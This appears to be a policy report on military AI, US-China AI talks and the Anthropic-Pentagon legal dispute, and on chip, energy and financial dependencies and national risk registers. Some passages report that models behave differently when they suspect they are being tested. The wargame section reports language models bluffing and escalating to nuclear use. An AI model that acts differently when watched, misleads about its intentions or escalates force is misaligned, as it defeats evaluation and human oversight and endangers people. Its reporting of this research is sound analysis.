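| Submit standard methods for testing and validation | 3 October 2026 | Only where officials think publication appropriate |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the most important policy for weapons. The 2023 version required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and required senior officials to review most new systems. It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. There is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons",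 and a drone that falls outside the directive's definition can escape review.

The administration has serious reasons for moving fast. Its officials believe that competitors are already using AI for war and spying with little regard for human oversight, and that earlier rules kept good tools from American troops. They argue that precise AI-assisted operations can spare civilians, and that relying on a single supplier left soldiers vulnerable, a concern heightened by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes a fairly favourable view in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz). He sees the government using contracts to gain some control over technology it depends on but did not build, and requiring both speed and safeguards.

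Critics object more to the safeguards the memorandum removed than to the adoption of AI. The 2024 framework listed forbidden uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing comparable replaces it. The new text contains a promise to respect the law but little guidance for agencies on how to do so. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to many noncitizens.

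Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the policy and welcomes its emphasis on human responsibility. But he questions whether this White House will respect the checks that make that responsibility meaningful. Both he and Nguyen want Congress involved, and Nguyen would write the main safeguards into law. That would also help with EPIC's complaint, because a president can rescind a framework but not a statute.

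CNAS considers the urgency appropriate but thinks trust will soon limit military use more than capability does. If a targeting system has learned the wrong goal, making it more capable makes it better at finding the wrong targets. Tests may not reveal the problem if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of such suspicion more than 80% of the time in some alignment evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, whereas soldiers and spies need them to keep secrets, deceive enemies and help use force, but only with authorisation. This is harder to teach a model than a flat rule against such behaviour.

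The timetable supports some of this criticism. Agencies had to speed up procurement by the same day that standard testing methods were due, and the agreements with eight companies came before either. The memorandum does not require agencies to wait for the tests before adopting AI. Officials could reasonably answer that a model used to summarise documents does not need the same proof as one that guides a weapon. But with the 2024 framework gone, outsiders cannot see which uses officials think need stronger proof.

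### What is known about China

China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has since sought to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS, and Beijing sees AI as a chance to disrupt American military superiority. AI probably appeals to the PLA partly because its officer corps is weak. For years PLA publications have complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. Software that proposes a plan would help such officers most.

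Researchers can track some of the AI work of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) through published contracts. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the PLA in 2023 and 2024. These contracts show what the PLA wants to buy, which may be very different from what its units can use. Open-weight models have also helped the PLA's AI efforts. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work.

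China's military use of AI also faces clear limits. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and systems they could not trust. Their worries make it harder to believe that China is adopting military AI without concern for oversight, although its generals could still go ahead despite them. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. It also has fewer advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's own chipmakers were "probably many years behind", but he was defending the export controls at the time (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

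### Routes to escalation

A war that neither side wants could begin because leaders have too little time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and staff need seven to confirm the launch, which leaves five for a decision. If AI confirms it in two minutes, leaders have ten. AI can therefore make a crisis safer, as long as leaders use the extra time to think. They may not if they expect the enemy to strike again within minutes, or if they have already authorised machines to respond. Several experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would shorten decision times and make it politically easier to go to war.

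Leaders may also misread each other's signals. A government might send an uncrewed ship towards a disputed island to show restraint, while the other side takes it for the start of an attack. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND explored such problems in a wargame with human players, and the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Uncrewed systems may make a first shot more likely, but there is some real-world evidence that they may also make a forceful reply less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

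Fear of falling behind can be dangerous even before a crisis begins. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, which could make missile submarines easy to track. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this danger to deterrence. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and AI cannot speed up sea trials as much as calculations. But even the expectation of such a breakthrough gives each side a reason to cut testing short. American targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason to consider full autonomy, and Chinese planners can use that doctrine to justify considering it too.

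Overtrust in machine advice adds to the risk of escalation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and those with more experience were less prone to either error. A rapid rollout could leave many officers with just enough experience to rely on AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse under fire.

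Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. He also concedes in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Each route to escalation is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of AI starting a war.

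### Wargames played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all led by the same language model, for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from that period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and even without provocation. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The result is dated, since no army would choose those models today.

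Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the idea with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, which let Payne study bluffing, and the models bluffed well. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the concessions available to them. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and became much more aggressive when it knew the game would end on a set turn.

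Neither experiment predicts what states would do. A model responding to a prompt loses nothing in a simulated war, and it lacks the advisers, allies, voters and children that a president has to consider. Models also learn about nuclear crises from histories, strategic theory and fiction, which describe many more confrontations than retreats. The results depend on the rules of the game, as GPT-5.2's response to a deadline shows, and 21 games among three models are a small sample. The experiments do support a narrower warning that if an officer asked a model like these for options in a crisis, a detail in the question that he thought unimportant could sharply change its advice.

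*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with how language models responded when simulating the experts' teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on many specific actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths barely changed the models' choices. A planner who used models to simulate Chinese leaders would therefore risk mistaking the models' tendencies for those of the leaders.

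### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China began discussing an emergency line for AI in 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The idea of the line then lapsed until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both capitals.

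On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

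Both governments still had to decide what the channel was for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to call. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. A quick call could stop the victim from treating such an accident as an act of war. But governments would have a strong reason not to call, because the caller would have to admit that it had lost control of a system and perhaps reveal what the system could do.

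On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met on the same trip, but agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

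Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither government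 had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

An incident channel requires less trust than a limit on weapons, because neither side has to inspect the other's software, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on an existing line, and Beijing declined the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency occurs.

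## Economic power, supply chains and dependence on suppliers

A state needs money for drones, interceptors and AI models, and it depends on private firms, many of them abroad, for most of the parts. Faster economic growth gives a government more tax revenue to spend on its forces. A state that controls a scarce input can delay another's production. When China began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals in April 2025, some carmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States halted production within weeks because they could not get magnets. An economic shock can also shrink a state's armed forces. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain cut its defence budget by about 8% over four years and retired its Harrier jets early. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warned in its annual threat assessment that competition over supply chains and technology was one source of "interconnected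 risks".

### Inventing first or adopting widely

Commercial inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than new weapons have. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant ships. It let navies work out their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them. Scholars disagree about which state gains most from such a technology.

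According to the leading-sector theory, the advantage goes to the state that invents first, because it dominates a new industry while that industry is growing fastest and earns large profits before others catch up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the advantage instead goes to the state that best spreads a general-purpose technology, one that most industries can use, through its economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American factories adopted machine tools more widely and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United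 States. It did not, and computers spread further through the American economy than through Japan's.

A country with worse AI technology can gain more from it if more of its workers use it. Suppose country A's newest model makes each worker who uses it 20% more productive, and country B's older model adds 15%. If 20% of A's workers use AI and 40% of B's do, output rises by 4% in A and 6% in B.

A planner who believes the leading-sector theory will spend on the best laboratories, guard their model weights and try to slow rival laboratories, for instance with export controls. A planner who agrees with Ding will spend more on training engineers and on helping ordinary firms and agencies use the models they can already buy. That planner will also worry less about a stolen model, since the thief still has to put it to use across an economy.

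Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and the winners had other advantages, such as America's huge domestic market. AI may also behave differently from machine tools. Pruet and colleagues consider how AI might improve as a country adds computing power. If it improves gradually, a state that is slightly behind loses little by waiting. If it improves abruptly at some threshold, a small lead could be decisive, and the state that is behind has a reason to attack before its rival reaches the threshold. They also describe a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as hacking and ordinary in others.

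The middle case probably fits 2026 best. A lead of four to seven months is long enough to matter in hacking, where attackers can use a new model the day they get it. It is very short for an economy, because firms take years to reorganise their work. Ding's theory is therefore the better guide for a ten-year defence plan, but it is poorly suited to predicting the next few months.

The United States is the leading developer of AI but ranked only 24th in its use in the second half of 2025, when Microsoft estimated that 28% of its working-age people used generative AI. The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. Microsoft based its estimates largely on usage records from its own products, so they are less reliable for countries such as China, where people mostly use other firms' software. In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025,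 up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its production line around AI or only uses it to draft letters. These adoption figures measure how widely AI is used and provide little evidence of how much anyone has gained from it.

### Beckley's measure of national power

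To compare the results of different growth rates, a planner needs some way of turning an economy into an estimate of power. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, proposed a simple one in *The Power of Nations* (2018):

Power = GDP × GDP per head

GDP counts everything a country produces, including what it must spend on feeding and policing its own people. A large, poor country has little left over for competing with others. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War even though China's economy was bigger. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head roughly allows for this. Beckley found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than either GDP alone or a widely used index that counts things like soldiers, steel and population.

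Suppose two countries start with the same GDP and the same population, and neither population changes. One economy grows by 4% a year for ten years and the other by 2%. Every starting value in the table is 100.

| | GDP | GDP per head | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% growth | 148 | 148 | 219 |
| 2% growth | 122 | 122 | 149 |
| Ratio | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.47 |

With a constant population, GDP per head grows as fast as GDP, so the power ratio is the GDP ratio squared. If the faster country's extra growth had come entirely from population growth, its GDP per head would match its rival's and the power ratio would be only 1.21. This difference matters for AI, which could raise output without adding people.

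Forecasts of how much AI will raise economic growth vary widely. Some heads of AI companies have suggested growth of 10% to 20% a year, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), while economists generally expect much less because chips, data centres and adoption all take time. Ten years of growth at 10%, compared with 2%, would give a power ratio of 4.5. The choice of forecast therefore affects a planner's answer much more than refining the formula could.

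Critics object that multiplying GDP by GDP per head is an arbitrary way to allow for a population's needs. Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz (2020) instead subtract the estimated cost of keeping everyone alive from GDP. Multiplying by GDP per head also gives strange results. On World Bank figures for 2024, at market exchange rates, Ireland scores nearly twice as high as Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. This is partly because foreign multinationals book large profits in Ireland. A country full of foreign-owned data centres could look stronger than it is in the same way.

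The result also depends on the exchange rate. At market rates, the same data make the United States about ten times as powerful as China, but adjusting for China's lower prices reduces the ratio to about 2.4. The adjusted figure is better for soldiers' pay and the market one for imported chips, so neither is right for a whole army. The measure also omits the will to fight. The United States failed to win in Vietnam and Afghanistan against enemies that were far poorer by any measure. Beckley's formula is reasonable for estimating how two large states' resources might compare in ten years, but not for deciding how many missiles to buy.

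### Advanced chips made in Taiwan

A growth forecast can also go wrong because one supplier stops delivering. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at one company, TSMC. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on TSMC to make them.

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated what a crisis over Taiwan would do to output in its first year:

| | Blockade | War |
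|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −12.2% | −40% |
| China | −8.9% | −16.7% |
| United States | −3.3% | −6.7% |
| World | −5% | −10.2% |

A war would cost the world about $10 trillion. This estimate covers lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips. It predates most of the current spending on AI, so the American loss might now be larger. Other estimates are lower. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated in 2022 that a blockade would disrupt more than $2 trillion of economic activity, but its estimate left out many knock-on effects.

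A planner can use an estimate of a war's economic damage to judge how much to spend on reducing it. An American loss of 6.7% of GDP is about $2 trillion. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the expected loss is $20 billion a year. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States. If those factories would reduce the loss by a fifth, they would save an average of $4 billion a year and repay the public money in about ten years. This result depends mostly on the chance of war, which nobody knows. At 3% a year, the factories would repay the money in just over three years.

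TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona but still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first. If Taiwan were blockaded, existing data centres could run for years on the chips they have, but they could not grow, and developers who had planned on much more computing power would have to ration what they had. China would probably lose less of its AI supply than the United States, because export controls have already pushed its developers towards Chinese chips. The controls may therefore have weakened one of China's reasons for leaving Taiwan's factories alone, though China still imports many other kinds of chip from the island.

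### Electricity and data centres

Countries need enough electricity to run the chips they acquire. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will use 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The increase is equal to the continuous output of about 60 large nuclear reactors.

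The United States has the largest share of the world's data centres but cannot easily build power stations as fast as China. It added roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while China added about 430. Most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity, but the gap is still very wide. Chinese developers therefore have a better supply of electricity, although American developers have a better supply of chips.

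Data centres are also built close together, which creates a risk for other users of the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 of them to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. The grid lost some 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act to stop the voltage from rising too high, even though there had been no attack. A planner who treats data centres only as targets to protect would miss the damage that their own protective equipment can do to a city's power supply.

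It also matters how quickly a government could take over computing power in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring the time between a decision to use a country's computers for a national purpose and their becoming available. A country with fewer chips than its rival might have the advantage if it could redirect them within a week while the rival spent months negotiating with chip owners.

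### Concentrated investment

Private investors pay for most of the development of advanced AI. Pruet and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at more than $100 billion in 2024, and say the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion that year. The government can use models it could hardly have afforded to develop itself, but only as long as investors continue to fund them.

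In October 2025 the Bank of England said that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The five largest companies made up about 30% of the S&P 500 index of American shares, a higher concentration than at any time in the previous 50 years. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

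The previous autumn, the Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, had compared the boom to the dotcom bubble but thought a crash less likely to bring down banks, because technology companies were paying for the investment mainly from their own cash. That reassurance is getting weaker. In December 2025 the Bank of England reported industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

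The firms also depend on one another financially. CNAS warns about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports strong sales and the developer reports a large investment, though none of the money came from people who use AI. Financial trouble at either company soon spreads to the other.

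For a defence ministry, a crash would be worse than an ordinary recession. Tax revenue would fall just as its suppliers ran short of cash, and a developer might sell its staff and data centres to whoever could pay. CNAS adds that a single provider could become too big to fail, so the government could no longer credibly threaten to punish it. Spreading the market among many firms would avoid this but make it harder to control who gets powerful models. Ordinary savers are also more involved now. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the most any company has raised in a listing.

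### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

Well before that listing, Anthropic had become a military supplier that the Pentagon could not quickly replace. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

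In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible.

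Hegseth called these concerns understandable when the two sides met on 24 February 2026, but he would not give a supplier a veto. The department believed that elected leaders and the law should decide how soldiers use a weapon, and it already had other suppliers who had not raised the issue. Its position has considerable merit, because a company that can rule out two uses could also rule out others, and voters cannot remove its directors. Amodei's position also has merit, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer what its product cannot safely do.

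Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the product is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to military work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Governments had normally kept that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

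### Two courts, two answers

Much of the legal argument depended on how much control a developer keeps over a model it has delivered. The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on government systems, but later withdrew the claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could neither see how the department used the model nor technically enforce its restrictions, which were contractual promises.

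On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic just after calling it a threat, and were still discussing work with its Mythos model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. It also covered eight other agencies that had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reported.

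The federal appeals court in Washington heard a challenge to the designation under the second law, which concerns government purchasing. In April it declined to suspend that designation, after weighing possible financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would train in more.

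The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. This is a real weakness in any arrangement where the supplier keeps improving the product. But every leading developer issues updates and trains its models to refuse some requests, so the court's reasoning could apply to any of them. It is hard to see what distinguishes Anthropic apart from its dispute with the Pentagon. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

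Supporters of the Pentagon think the California ruling missed the practical problem. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a commander faces uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a tool his mission depends on. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. His argument is a good reason to write clear contracts and to avoid suppliers whose terms the department cannot accept, but a weaker reason to bar other firms from dealing with those suppliers.

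Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

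### How long it takes to change supplier

Under the narrower ban, which stands for now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. Contractors have to find out whether the software they use includes Claude, which is hard when a product uses several models in the background.

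*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) put the end of the Pentagon's classified migration about seven months after the designation. In the meantime, the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, the disagreement was narrower than that by the end of the talks, so he may have been referring to terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

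The seven-month figure for replacing a major AI supplier is useful to planners because governments seldom do this in public. An agency whose supplier withdrew could keep running the copy on its own network, since the developer could not disable it. NSPM-11 now requires the same protection across national security systems. But the copy would soon be out of date. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that the newest models can handle would nearly triple in seven months.

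Keeping a second supplier ready shortens the wait, and the Pentagon took a step toward this in May through agreements with eight companies. But preparation has to start early, since Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting. Adding suppliers also does not solve a chip shortage, because nearly all leading American models run on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

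## Frameworks that combine technological, economic and military risks

A blockade of Taiwan would cause a naval crisis, a financial shock and a shortage of AI chips at once, but in most governments a different office handles each of these. Planners have two main ways to consider such risks together. A risk register scores every risk on the same scales, while a strategic framework groups risks by what a government could do about them, usually without scoring them.

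### How Britain scores its risks

Britain first published a list of national risks in 2008, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how officials assess national risks. For each risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which panels of experts challenge. Officials then choose one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. They also score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

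Each risk's likelihood and impact scores determine its place on a five-by-five matrix. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. Ministers can then compare it with a flood or a cyberattack. The matrix does not show which kind of harm produced an impact score, so a risk that would kill many people may share a square with one that would mainly cost money.

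The likelihood bands also cover different periods. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, but the chance of a malicious attack over two years, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years falls in the third band. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 9.7%, which would put an accident in the fourth band. Anyone who compares positions on the chart without allowing for this will tend to underrate attacks.

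### Where AI appears in the British system

In 2023 the register warned that AI could spread harmful misinformation or make the British economy less competitive, the BBC reported. The 2026 guide treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, like climate change. The guide also discusses AI under cyberattacks, which it can make faster, more efficient and easier for beginners, but does not list it among the most significant risks.

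Officials assess chronic risks separately. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 of them under seven themes. They include AI-enabled cybercrime and the concentration of technology in a few firms, according to MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks,’ government report says* (2025). Whoever is responsible for an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, must give evidence of how chronic risks make it worse. This sensibly avoids counting AI twice, but the chart then doesn't show how much of the cyber score is due to AI.

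"Chronic" is also an odd word for a danger that grows this quickly. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks about 34 times as long after two years, the period the register uses for attacks. An official who scores a cyberattack today therefore has to guess what models will be able to do by the end of that period, and past attacks are little help.

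Jarvis (2026) explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the science ministry keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The ministry does not appear to have published the register, so outsiders cannot compare those scenarios with pandemics or floods.

British officials also use scenarios outside the matrix. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. They range from slow progress with little disruption to very rapid progress that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department can check whether a policy would work in all five. The scenarios cover economic and security effects together, but ministers cannot use them to rank AI against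 other dangers.

### The Dutch method

Dutch analysts also place scenarios on a chart of likelihood and impact, but they base the impact score on how much a scenario would damage each of six national interests: territorial security, physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. Each interest has its own criteria, such as deaths, financial cost or disruption to daily life. The analysts rate the scenario on each criterion from A (limited harm) to E (catastrophic harm), or zero if there is no harm, and then combine the ratings into an overall impact score.

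Suppose each letter counts three times as much as the one before, so that A is worth 1, B 3, C 9, D 27 and E 81. An explosion at a chemical plant gets a D for physical safety and nothing else, for a total of 27. A campaign of AI-generated disinformation before an election gets a D for political stability and Cs for the economy and the international order, for a total of 45. The Dutch method ranks the disinformation campaign higher and records which interests it would damage, whereas a rule based only on the worst harm would rate the two equally.

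Adding up harm across areas suits AI risks, since many of them would do moderate harm in several areas at once. But the total depends on the weights. With these weights, three Cs count as much as one D, and no measurement can show whether a given loss of trust in elections is as bad as a given number of deaths. The British score avoids some of the argument over weights by following the worst consequences, but it ignores much of the remaining harm.

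### Why a matrix can put risks in the wrong order

A matrix can rank a small risk above a large one because each band covers a wide range. For example, an impact score of 4 might cover losses from £1 billion to £10 billion.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 6% | £1.1 billion | 4, 4 | £66 million |
| Data centre failure | 4% | £9 billion | 3, 4 | £360 million |

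The flood ranks higher, even though its expected loss is less than a fifth as large. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when more frequent hazards are less severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. National risks roughly follow this pattern, since small floods are common and catastrophic pandemics are rare.

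The register's defenders reasonably argue that a more precise scale would mostly record guesses, because nobody knows the chance of a major cyberattack to within a percentage point. They also point out that Britain uses the register to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of electricity or water. An emergency generator is useful whichever of two risks ranks higher. But these arguments don't help a minister decide which of the two to spend money on preventing.

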